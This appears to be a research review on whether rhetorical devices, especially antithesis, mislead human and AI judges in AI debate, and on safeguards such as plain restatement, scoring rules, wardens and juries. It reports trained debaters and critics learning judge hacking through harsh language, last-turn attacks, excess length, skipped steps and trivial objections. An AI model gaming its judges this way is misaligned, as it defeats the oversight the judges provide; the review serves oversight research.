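|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
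| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect alone. Only 72 to 76 judges saw each device, so the wide intervals reflect small samples as much as weak effects. There is also no evidence that any device works better than another. The experiment supports a claim only about the four as a group.

### The advantage of speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. Speaking order seems to have influenced verdicts more than any of the devices did, and its effect was the opposite of earlier findings that judges favour the second speaker.

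It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Liu and colleagues fixed the speaking order within each story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the necklace story and one about a missing quarterback, and always second in the stories about a stolen briefcase and a stolen school trophy. Comparing the two speaking positions therefore also compares two different pairs of stories. The model may simply have written better cases for the innocent suspects in the second pair.

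The trophy mystery results favour speaking order as the explanation. The mystery was easy for readers of the original, with 1,161 calling the culprit guilty and 156 calling him innocent. But only 51% of the judges who explained their verdicts got it right. Something about the debate made the mystery harder, and speaking order is one possible cause. Swapping the order within each story would have separated the effect of order from the effect of the story.

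### Judges who noticed

After giving a verdict, the judges answered questions about bias, which the researchers defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might sway a judge. Of the 297 who had read a debate with a rhetorical device, 88 correctly said which side seemed more biased. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

This correlation doesn't show that noticing a device protects a judge, because the questions came after the verdict. Someone who has just voted against a debater may be more likely to call that debater biased. The judges who identified the side were also about as accurate as the others in naming the culprit (52% against 51%). That makes some sense, since half of the devices supported the right answer, and discounting a device in those debates moves a judge away from the truth.

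Judges were poor at detecting the devices. About 55% reported biased debating when a device was present, compared with 49% in plain debates. Only 33 judges named the right kind of device. Those who said they were familiar with the device were just as likely to follow it, and judges who felt very sure of their verdicts were right less than half the time.

The finding about physical evidence has a similar problem. Of the 56 judges whose written explanations relied mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons. Most of this gap comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with only 4 of the other 16. The important physical evidence in that story is the heel marks, so citing it is nearly the same as accusing Fiona. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly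 worse than the rest.

Judges who relied on physical evidence also followed the devices, choosing the side with the device 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained their verdicts. One judge who wrongly accused the colonel wrote that the side they chose "presents a more persuasive argument", citing the large pockets. The device in that debate was verbosity, which the judge didn't mention. A researcher who read only the explanation would have attributed the mistake to a misreading of the evidence.

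### What the design leaves open

Liu and colleagues first tested the rhetorical devices on six AI judges, which read each plain debate and each version with a device. They kept a version only if at least one judge switched to the side using the device and none switched away from that side. Otherwise, the model wrote another version.

The screening doesn't make the human result circular, because the human judges had no part in choosing the debates. But 8.6 points is an estimate for devices that had already shown some promise, and an average device might have less effect. Some devices could also have passed the screening by luck, since an AI judge may change its verdict between two readings for no good reason. On the other hand, a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked, so the screened debates may be a fair guide to what such a debater would write.

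The AI judges' verdicts are also weak evidence of how easily devices sway AI judges, because the researchers went looking for debates in which verdicts changed. In one debate about the trophy, jargon on the wrong side led all six judges to accuse the innocent suspect, though five of them had judged the plain version correctly.

Verbosity and anchoring changed more than wording. Verbosity added a new reason and new facts, and a judge isn't obviously wrong to find two reasons more convincing than one. Anchoring changed which facts a speech returned to. Fallacies also involve more than wording, because they are defects in the reasoning itself. Only jargon came close to saying the same thing in different words, and its estimated effect of 7.2 points is compatible with zero.

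The model also wrote each rebuttal from a fixed summary of the other side's argument, without seeing the actual wording. No debater could therefore point out that a technical term was empty or that a choice between two options was false, so the experiment removed debate's main defence against deception for the devices it was testing. The judges did read a rebuttal of the underlying argument, which makes the result relevant to the worry that an impression can survive a refutation.

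The main analysis treats the 369 verdicts as independent, although they come from only four stories. If the devices happened to suit these four, the interval understates the uncertainty about other debates.

The false dilemma, one of the seven fallacies tested, was the closest thing in the experiment to antithesis. For this fallacy, the model was told to present two exclusive options and leave out plausible alternatives. An antithesis often suggests the same choice without asserting it, as when the library debater for 1898 sets ink against stone, but either can occur without the other. The experiment also had only 16 debates and 76 judges for all seven fallacies, or about eleven judges per fallacy, which is too few to give a separate estimate for the false dilemma.

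### Style and content in human debates

Researchers have studied competitive debates between people for longer than AI debates, and with real audiences. Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, analysed 118 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, in which panels of experts argue about a policy before a live audience. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains more votes wins.

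The researchers trained a model to predict the winner from the transcript. Using linguistic features alone, it was right 66.1% of the time, compared with 51% for always picking the more successful side of the motion. Accuracy rose to 73.7% when the model also estimated which topics were inherently stronger for one side. In a debate on the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for abolitionists however they phrase it.

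The 66.1% accuracy overstates how much can be predicted from style in the ordinary sense. The linguistic features included how many words each side used to answer its opponent, which is part of the argument. A model without these word counts and some other features of sentences and arguments, but with formality, hedging, emotional vocabulary and connecting words, was 59.3% accurate.

In the discussion phase, speakers used contrast words such as "but" and "however" more often on topics that the model rated as weak for them. This may be because people with little to say rely on contrasts, or because people on weak ground spend more time conceding points and answering objections. Winners and losers did not differ significantly in how often they used these words. Counting such words would also miss any antithesis that doesn't contain one.

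These debates also have no known correct answers. Wang and colleagues inferred a topic's strength largely from how it related to winning, so a "strong" topic is one that persuades audiences. Three people who rated topics without knowing the results also found more strong ones on the winning side (44% against 30%), although they often disagreed with one another. This gives some support to the idea that better arguments tend to win, but we can't tell from it how often a false argument won because of its style.

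More recent work finds no general advantage for rhetoric. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) relates changes in belief to three classical kinds of appeal: to reasoning, to emotion and to the speaker's credibility. Among 32 people and in 750 cases from an earlier dataset, appeals to reasoning and emotion had no clear association with persuasion, and appeals to credibility were associated with slightly less persuasion. These are again correlations, and persuaders may have cited their credentials when they were already losing.

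*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that when AI systems discuss a judgement among themselves, agents with "stronger rhetorical power" may pull the others towards plausible but fallacious conclusions. The suggestion comes from reading individual cases. Khan and colleagues have firmer evidence that debaters' prose can mislead a judge. Their AI judges were most accurate when debaters could present only quotations, and any prose of the debaters' own helped the wrong side. Balanced phrasing is only one of the many ways a debater can mislead with prose.

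### Looking for antithesis itself

No published experiment appears to vary antithesis alone in an AI debate. The closest study by title is *The Effects of the Use of Antithetical Statements On Attitude Change* (Willis, 1971), an empirical master's thesis in communication. Its abstract does not give a result. Even a clear result would concern whether a speaker changes an audience's attitudes, which is a different task from choosing between two answers after hearing both sides.

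In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025) found that contrast between images can backfire. They showed people in Switzerland advertisements urging them to use public transport. One version set a crossed-out image of smoking cars beside an image of a train in green countryside, while the other used a single image with the same written message. In two experiments, with 240 and 259 participants, the contrasting version made people feel more strongly that someone was trying to limit their freedom to choose, and this feeling was associated with less persuasion.

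Bünzli and colleagues had predicted this because the contrast reduces many options to two. A debate judge has already agreed to choose between two answers, so an antithesis takes away much less freedom. One of the advertisements also had an extra picture, so the contrast was not the only difference between them. Tests of verbal antithesis face the same problem, because it is hard to add a contrast without adding content.

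Outside debate, *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's wording can change people's decisions while the evidence stays the same. This is another reason to expect phrasing to have some effect, but the study does not isolate antithesis or include an opposing debater.

### How to run the missing experiment

A direct test would use questions with known answers. Each question would have four versions of the debate, with antithesis on neither side, only the right side, only the wrong side, or both. The versions should be otherwise identical, and the judge should get the same evidence with each.

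Writing those pairs is the hard part. Modern scholars, like the ancient handbooks, disagree about whether antithesis needs parallel grammar, as *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024) notes, so the experiment should test both possibilities. Here are three ways for the library debater to present the same two facts:

- **Opposed and parallel:** "The clerk wrote his date in ink; the masons cut theirs in stone."
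- **Opposed only:** "The clerk used ink for his date, while the masons' is in stone."
- **Separated:** One sentence mentions the clerk's ink, and another, several lines later, mentions the masons' stone.

The first two versions have thirteen words each, so comparing them shows what the balanced grammar adds. Comparing the second with the third shows what the debater gains by putting the facts side by side, which Aristotle thought made opposites easier to grasp. The third version, which separates the facts, would need the same total length and surrounding sentences.

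Before any judge sees the debates, other readers should check that the versions make the same claims with the same degree of certainty. "A pen can slip; a stone will stay" is persuasive partly because "will" is stronger than "can", so comparing it with a plain version that softened "will" would test confidence as well as form. The readers should also rate how natural each sentence sounds, because a clumsy paraphrase could make the rhetorical figure seem more persuasive than it is, as may have happened in the rhyme experiments. The antitheses on the right and wrong sides should also be about equally well made.

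The plain versions must not contain some other form of the same contrast. Zamaraeva and colleagues searched papers for such forms, including "instead of", "as opposed to", "not only X but Y" and "this is not to say", and a similar search would catch most slips. People would still have to read the debates, because a comma before "not" often has nothing to do with antithesis. Corrective negation should have its own set of pairs.

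Researchers should vary the speaking order within every question and keep the debates in which the antithesis fails. They could start with fixed transcripts, which isolate the effect of the wording, and then run debates in which the opponent sees the antithesis and can answer it. If the shift in verdicts disappeared once the opponent could reply, debate would be correcting the problem by itself.

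The shift to compare with the 8.6 points is half the difference between accuracy when only the right side uses the figure and accuracy when only the wrong side does. The harm that matters most for oversight is the drop in accuracy from debates where neither side uses the figure to debates where only the wrong side does. If accuracy is lower when both sides use the figure than when neither does, the figure either helps wrong answers more than right ones or distracts judges from the evidence.

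Detecting a smaller effect requires a larger sample. The sample sizes below assume that judges are right half the time without the rhetorical device, and that the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Comparison | Judges per condition, 8.6-point shift | Judges per condition, 3-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right side only against wrong side only | 129 | about 1,090 |
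| Neither side against wrong side only | about 520 | about 4,350 |

The top-row comparison needs far fewer people because antithesis raises accuracy in one condition and lowers it in the other, which doubles the gap. The 3-point column is probably more realistic, because even the largest effect of antimetabole on ratings was very small, and antithesis alone is a subtler change than an extra argument or a page of jargon.

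These numbers are correct only if every verdict is independent, and verdicts from many judges on the same question are not. Suppose the gap between the two one-sided conditions varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points. With four questions, that variation alone leaves a standard error of 5 points, however many judges take part, which is almost as large as the 6-point gap that a 3-point shift produces. With 100 questions, the standard error from this source falls to 1 point. An experiment with AI judges could collect thousands of verdicts in an afternoon, but it would need the new questions just as much, and its results would have to be reported separately from those for human judges.

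## Do more persuasive debaters lead judges towards the truth?

More persuasive debaters sometimes lead judges towards the truth. If whatever makes debaters more persuasive also makes judges more accurate, then a persuasive figure of speech is harmless or even useful. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Later experiments with different questions, judges and ways of improving the debaters had more mixed results. The link between persuasiveness and accuracy is most clearly in doubt when developers train debaters on the judge's verdicts.

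### Choosing the most persuasive draft

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. When they saw only the question and two possible answers, AI judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After a debate, the figures were 76% and 88%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, they were only 54% and 78%.

To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had a model write several drafts of each speech, often 16. A second model then picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. The second model had no access to the story or the correct answer, so it selected for persuasiveness alone.

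Twenty debaters, with different underlying models and amounts of selection, then competed in a tournament. The researchers rated them on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with this probability:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

A debater with a 100-point lead therefore wins about 64% of debates. Each debater had one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the gap was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When two copies of the same model debated a new set of questions, judges were also more accurate if the model had a higher rating.

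Selecting the most persuasive drafts had the opposite effect with consultants, who argue without an opponent. It helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, so judges became less accurate.

But the selection may have rewarded good evidence more than good phrasing. The stronger debaters used more and longer quotations that matched the story, while the weaker ones more often made quotations up. A story usually contains more support for the right answer than for the wrong one, so the easiest way to persuade a judge was to find the right passage. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the software that checked quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was correct.

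Two other features of the experiment probably favoured the truth. The debaters were commercial models trained to be honest, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, although the researchers revised the instructions to discourage this. The researchers also limited the length of speeches, because AI judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. Telling a debater to write 200 or 300 words instead of 100 raised its rating, so without the limit some debaters would have become more persuasive just by writing more.

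### Debates without a hidden story

Results from other settings were weaker. According to Kenton and colleagues, two 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and others found no significant gain when people judged one or two turns of debate between other people. In 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that skilled human debaters helped judges but GPT-4 debaters did not.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran experiments on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but compared with letting the judge answer alone, it clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work. Khan and colleagues had made their debaters more persuasive by choosing the best of several drafts, which made little difference in these experiments.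 Their result may therefore depend on the hidden stories and checked quotations.

In other settings too, judges seem to benefit from evidence they can trust. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and gave the AI debaters scientific sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies, in which only one AI argues. Judges who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one about half the time when the consultant argued for it.

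In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and judges answered before and after the debate.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
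| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for people looks larger than it is because they began almost nine points below 50%, so flipping a coin after the debate would have raised their accuracy by the same amount. With a group of about a hundred, the final score of 57.6% could also be luck. But debate probably did help. Accuracy after a debate was 61.3% when the results include a second group's answers, given after reading debates but before discussing them with other judges. People who heard a single consultant did no better afterwards (48.8%, down from 51.3%).

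Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma-3-4B's loss were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. The larger AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, also knew many of them, but it gave up so many right answers after the debates that its accuracy fell to chance. The debaters were equally skilled, but this did not protect a judge that couldn't follow them.

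### Judges who check and judges who summarise

A May 2026 study helps explain which weak judges benefit. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge saw the whole problem and had to decide whether the solution was correct.

The researchers tried five pairs of models. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that proposed the solution. In the other two, the critic made no clear difference. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

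The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what it said. In the three successful pairs, judges who reached a correct verdict had nearly always worked through the problem themselves, with or without a critic. In one of the failed pairs, judges did this in 67 to 82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Instead, they began to summarise what the two sides said and treat it as testimony.

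The study didn't vary wording, but a judge who only summarises seems more likely to fall for a well-made sentence than one who recalculates the answer, since the second judge has little reason to care how the critic put it. In a June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps judges above a certain level of ability.

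Judges who saw only the critic's first statement did as well as those who read the full debate, and the two groups gave the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. If a debater's wording influences judges like these at all, it probably does so at the start.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges, because several judges might cancel out one another's mistakes. Voting helped human judges. With majority voting, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and when confident judges' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the judges talked to one another and 62.2% afterwards.

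AI panels gained much less. Votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve significantly after a debate, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a phrase that misled one would probably mislead the others.

Requiring three copies of the judge to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges who disagreed with the other two gave in 53.8% of the time when the panel had to reach a consensus and 25.1% of the time when it didn't. These lone judges gave in more often when they had the right answer than when they had the wrong one, even though they had reported slightly more confidence when they were right. But each faced two judges who shared the same view, so being outnumbered may have swayed them more than the arguments did.

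Panels of seven judges with different underlying models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The members also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't show whether the models or the personalities caused the improvement.

### Better-written arguments that persuade less

In an earlier experiment, the best-written arguments did not win most often, which suggests that good writing does not win debates by itself. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four AI models 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked each model for its view several times in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated both for and against their own views, with a weaker model as the judge.

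All four models won more often when they argued for the position they already held. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told which model had written them, it preferred those that went against the writer's own position. It rated them clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more direct attacks on the other side.

In these debates, then, clear, aggressive writing did not necessarily win over the judge. One explanation is that a model argues less convincingly for something it doesn't believe, even when the writing is polished. Another is that the judge shared the debaters' opinions. AI models learn from similar data, and this judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing. If so, the better-written arguments lost because they defended a view the judge already rejected.

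The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the winning side was right. It does give some reason to doubt that polished language can easily overturn a judge's existing opinion. A judge with no opinion about when the Aldmere library opened might be easier to sway.

### When winning becomes the lesson

None of these experiments trained the debaters' underlying models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first to report that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, after earlier attempts had failed to show a significant gain. Like Khan and colleagues, it used reading comprehension questions about a text that the judge couldn't see.

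In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a harder test. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using only a weaker model's opinion of its solutions as the reward. The solutions improved at first. Then the model found ways to convince the weaker model judging it that had nothing to do with mathematics, such as sounding authoritative and skipping difficult steps. With this judge hacking, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

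In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct. The gain in peak accuracy over training without a critic is small, but accuracy also held up after the peak instead of falling. That is valuable in fields without an answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

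In early trials the critic could write as much as it liked, and its speeches grew until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this, though with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes still dominated. The limits also stop the critic from fully explaining errors that need more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without any restrictions will probably lead to judge hacking.

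Instructing the critic to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely did, and it raised trivial objections when it had no serious ones. Critics instructed to make the strongest possible case against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

The researchers also trained a critic on the true answers. It learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the weak judge of the truth, so these are separate skills.

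### Two training experiments that disagree

Other researchers saw judge hacking get worse during debate training. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained one player to solve mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions. The solutions improved, and with a weak judge they improved more than they did without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and in longer debates it saved the attack for its last turn, when nobody could reply.

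The solutions improved even though the judge got worse. This is possible because training can favour correct solutions even when the judge rejects most of them. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. Correct solutions then win three times as often as incorrect ones, so training still favours them.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their game, which give the critic the last word and never reward it for admitting that a solution is correct. The main game that Kenton and colleagues used had the same rules, so the rules can't be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of the problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also used a more capable judge. When Wells and colleagues tried a stronger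 judge, it too began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly and less often. Wells and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may also have played a part in their results.

A third group, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), selected the best of many attempts instead of training the models. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, they found that this too could produce solutions fitted to the judge's weaknesses, and that more rounds of debate reduced the problem. Improving the critic at the same time as the solver made no measurable difference. In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Researchers don't yet agree on how much of the benefit comes from training two opponents against each other.

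### Would training teach debaters to use antithesis?

None of these studies counted antitheses or tested whether they won votes. But training debaters on verdicts rewards any device that helps them win. Liu and colleagues found that four devices shifted human verdicts, and some reward models give higher scores to "not X but Y". Several of the training results add to the concern that debaters could learn to use a device habitually even if it gives them only a small advantage.

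A trick for winning over a judge can work on almost any question. Kenton and colleagues found that training on the judge's verdicts carried over better to new problems than training on the true answers. They suspect that an AI judge has much the same weaknesses whatever the subject, while a mathematical skill helps only with certain problems. Antithesis would be one such trick, since a debater can contrast ink with stone in a dispute about a library, or theory with practice in a dispute about almost anything.

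A word limit wouldn't discourage such a short figure either. If anything, tight limits make compact phrasing more valuable.

Antithesis might suit the critic's role particularly well. Debaters who defend rival answers can both use it, but in the mathematics games one player writes out a solution while the other only has to say what is wrong with it, in short, persuasive prose. If antithesis helped the critic more, the judge would reject correct solutions more often, as happened with harsh language.

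Training could make antithesis common even if it gives a debater only a small advantage. As a rough calculation, suppose a debater uses antithesis in 1% of its speeches and wins 53% of debates with it and 50% without. If each round of training multiplies the odds of using it by the ratio of those win rates, 1.06, the debater would use it in half its speeches after 79 rounds. Real training algorithms are more complicated and much noisier, and the three-point advantage is only a guess.

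Debaters might also not learn to use antithesis when stronger tricks are available, because a debater that can fool the judge with a blunt attack gains little from a subtler method. The critics in these experiments learned to use length, harshness and emphasis, but nobody reported that they learned elegance. Antithesis may matter more once developers have blocked the obvious tricks, or when the judge is too capable to fall for them.

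Wells and colleagues published the full debates on 20 questions at six stages of training, so researchers could, with little effort, count the antitheses and see whether they became more common as the critic learned to win. A rise wouldn't prove that antithesis won any votes, because the critic could have picked it up alongside another habit that did.

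## What could keep a judge from being swayed by phrasing?

A debater trained on verdicts will keep using any wording that wins, so protection has to come from the rules of the debate or from the judge. To counter phrasing directly, someone can restate both cases plainly or instruct the judge, through a scoring sheet or a warning, to ignore style. The judge can also ask what a contrast assumes. Juries and length limits are meant to improve judging in general, and they reduce the effect of phrasing only indirectly or by luck. No published experiment appears to test any of these safeguards against antithesis in an AI debate.

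### Restating both cases in plain words

The most direct safeguard removes the figure before the judge sees it. A separate model reads the debate and rewrites both cases in one plain format. For the Aldmere library, the result might look like this:

| | Case for "before" | Case for "after" |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A stone above the door has the date 1898. | The council minutes for June 1903 mention the first readers. |
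| Conclusion | The library opened in 1898. | The library opened in June 1903. |
| Objection to the other record | The clerk may have written the wrong date. | The stone may give the date of the building work. |

The case for 1898 now looks weak, while the honest case has lost nothing important. The case for 1898 infers an opening from a date on a stone without showing how the two are connected, and all that remains of its contrast between ink and stone is the remark that clerks make mistakes.

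A hastier restatement could weaken a good argument. Suppose the model summarises "The stone dates the walls; the minutes date the readers" as "The stone says 1898 and the minutes say 1903". The summary is accurate, but it omits the difference between building a library and opening one, which was the whole point of the reply. The judge is left with two rival dates, which helps the debater for 1898. The model could also repair a bad argument. If it turns "A pen can slip; a stone will stay" into "Carved dates are more reliable than written ones", it supplies a premise that the debater never stated.

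The judge therefore has to trust the restating model, and checking its sentences for errors isn't enough. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater who makes only correct claims and wins with the right answer can still choose which claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. They prove a version of this for a formal protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities. The debater can convey information about an unrelated hypothesis by shading each report too slightly to affect the outcome, and the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof concerns numbers, but a restating model has a similar freedom with prose. For example, it could put one side's best record first in every debate while keeping every sentence true.

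Each debater could read the restatement of its own case and object if anything is missing. This would add a round and might give the judge a new dispute to settle.

The closest tests come from research on AI judges outside debate. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines self-preference, the tendency of AI models to favour their own answers when judging. Rewriting the answers in another style, with little change to their meaning, reduced this bias from 18.7% to 7.2% for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and from 8.4% to 5.9% for another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. So part of the bias was a preference for a certain style. But some of the bias remained, and the new styles were "attractive" for Llama and "humorous" for Qwen rather than plain.

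*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a procedure closer to matched wording. A model first answers the question without seeing the candidate answers, to provide a sample of its natural style. A second prompt is then used to produce both candidate answers in that style, identical except for their essential content. This works well when the candidates differ by a word or two, such as "correct" and "incorrect". The two library cases, however, rely on different records and reasoning, so a restatement can match their layout and tone but little else.

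### Asking what a contrast assumes

Instead of restating the antithesis, a judge could ask the debater what must be true for it to support the answer. For "The clerk wrote his date in ink; the masons cut theirs in stone", the debater would have to state the two missing premises, that a lasting record is more likely to be accurate and that the date above the door is the date of opening. The opponent could then attack either one. Asked about "The stone dates the walls; the minutes date the readers", the honest debater would answer that a building can go up before it opens, which nobody would dispute. That answer takes one sentence, while the other debater's answer would undermine most of their case. The question also preserves the true distinction between building and opening, which a careless restatement would leave out.

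Results from the mystery-story experiment suggest that looking for gaps in reasoning helps judges more than looking for bias. Liu and colleagues sorted judges' written explanations of debates in which one side used a rhetorical device. Judges who mentioned a flaw in the reasoning chose the side with the device in 9 of 19 cases (47%). Those who alluded to bias chose it in 8 of 13 (62%), about the same as the 64% among judges who mentioned neither. These groups are tiny, and judges weren't assigned to look for flaws or bias, so careful readers may have been harder to fool anyway.

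Asking for premises takes up turns, but an extra turn may be worth having when the judge is weak. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues let the player who proposed a solution reply to the critic. With a weakened judge, this reply raised accuracy nearly to the usual judge's level without it. In preliminary trials with the usual judge, it made no difference. The player could use the reply to answer any kind of criticism, so the result is evidence about replies in general and only weak evidence about phrasing.

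### Scoring, warnings and training

The judge could use a scoring sheet that marks evidence, logic and replies separately and gives no marks for style. Other headings could still reward phrasing. One prompt in *InspireDebate* (2025), a system for evaluating and improving AI debaters, has the judge score emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement and relevance, and an antithesis could earn marks under the first three. Those headings make sense for judging how well somebody debates, but they would be a poor way to settle a factual question, such as when a library opened.

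Separate headings may still fail against antithesis, because a judge who mistakes the line about ink and stone for an argument will reward it under "logic". The heading for replies is safer because a judge can check the transcript to see whether the debater for 1898 ever answered the point about building work. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses similar rules, under which a debater concedes any argument they don't address, and a reply to an early argument counts for less if it comes only in the final speech. The second rule would discourage a debater from holding back an answer until nobody can respond, but it wouldn't apply to a new flourish in the last speech.

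Under the same rules, the judge is to ignore "speaking style, rhetoric, and presentation". Yet the panel of AI judges was so unreliable that the researchers stopped relying on its verdicts. It was unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the 60 debates, although the topics had been chosen with the aim of balance. A judge can therefore have a large, unexplained bias even under sensible rules. The imbalance may have had nothing to do with style, so it doesn't show that the judges disobeyed the rule about style.

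A general caution made readers less susceptible to rhyme, but an antithesis is harder to set aside, so more specific warnings might work better. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which examines how AI judges rate scientific ideas, proposes a module that extracts a text's stylistic features and advises the judge about them. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a warden, a model that watches a conversation between a person and a possibly manipulative AI system and privately advises the person. In a debate, a warden could point out that ink and stone don't indicate when the library opened.

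Such a system can easily spot a contrast, but it has to understand the dispute to tell whether the contrast is misleading or useful. If it warned about every antithesis, it would also make the judge suspicious of useful ones, such as the line about walls and readers. A warden that comments on the substance becomes a third debater with special influence over the judge, so the judge has to trust it as much as a model that restates the arguments.

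Training judges is slower but doesn't require another adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recommends giving human judges continuous feedback and calibration training, which teaches them to match their confidence to how often they are right. An AI judge would then learn from their decisions, and people would keep correcting it as the debaters improved. This would improve judging in general. To target phrasing, the training set could include minimal pairs, debates that differ only in an antithesis, so that judges learn when the wording alone has changed their verdict. Someone would have to write many such pairs with known answers, and write new ones when debaters find new tricks.

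Length limits do least against so short a figure, and they may cut off the longer reply that exposes it.

### Debate by jury

Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed debate-by-jury in a February 2026 talk. In this setup, several human judges oversee a debate instead of one. Voudouris calls this a partial remedy in the talk's abstract. It helps when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but combining their votes can strengthen a bias they share. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop the idea in a 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that diverse juries might make judges' systematic errors harder to exploit.

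The arithmetic explains both halves of the proposal. If each of five jurors is right with probability *p*, and they err independently, the majority is right with this probability:

P(majority correct) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

At *p* = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the jury is right 68% of the time. Suppose the wrong side then uses a phrase that appeals to all the jurors and leaves each one right only 46% of the time. The same formula gives about 43%, so the jury is now right less often than a single juror.

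In the worked model of phrasing, a fall from 60% to 46% corresponds to an advantage of 0.57 in log-odds, close to the top of the range that the mystery-story experiment supports. The middle row of this table uses the model's usual value of 0.35.

| Effect of the phrase on every juror | One juror | Five jurors | 25 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 0.35 | 51% | 53% | 56% |
| 0.57 | 46% | 43% | 34% |

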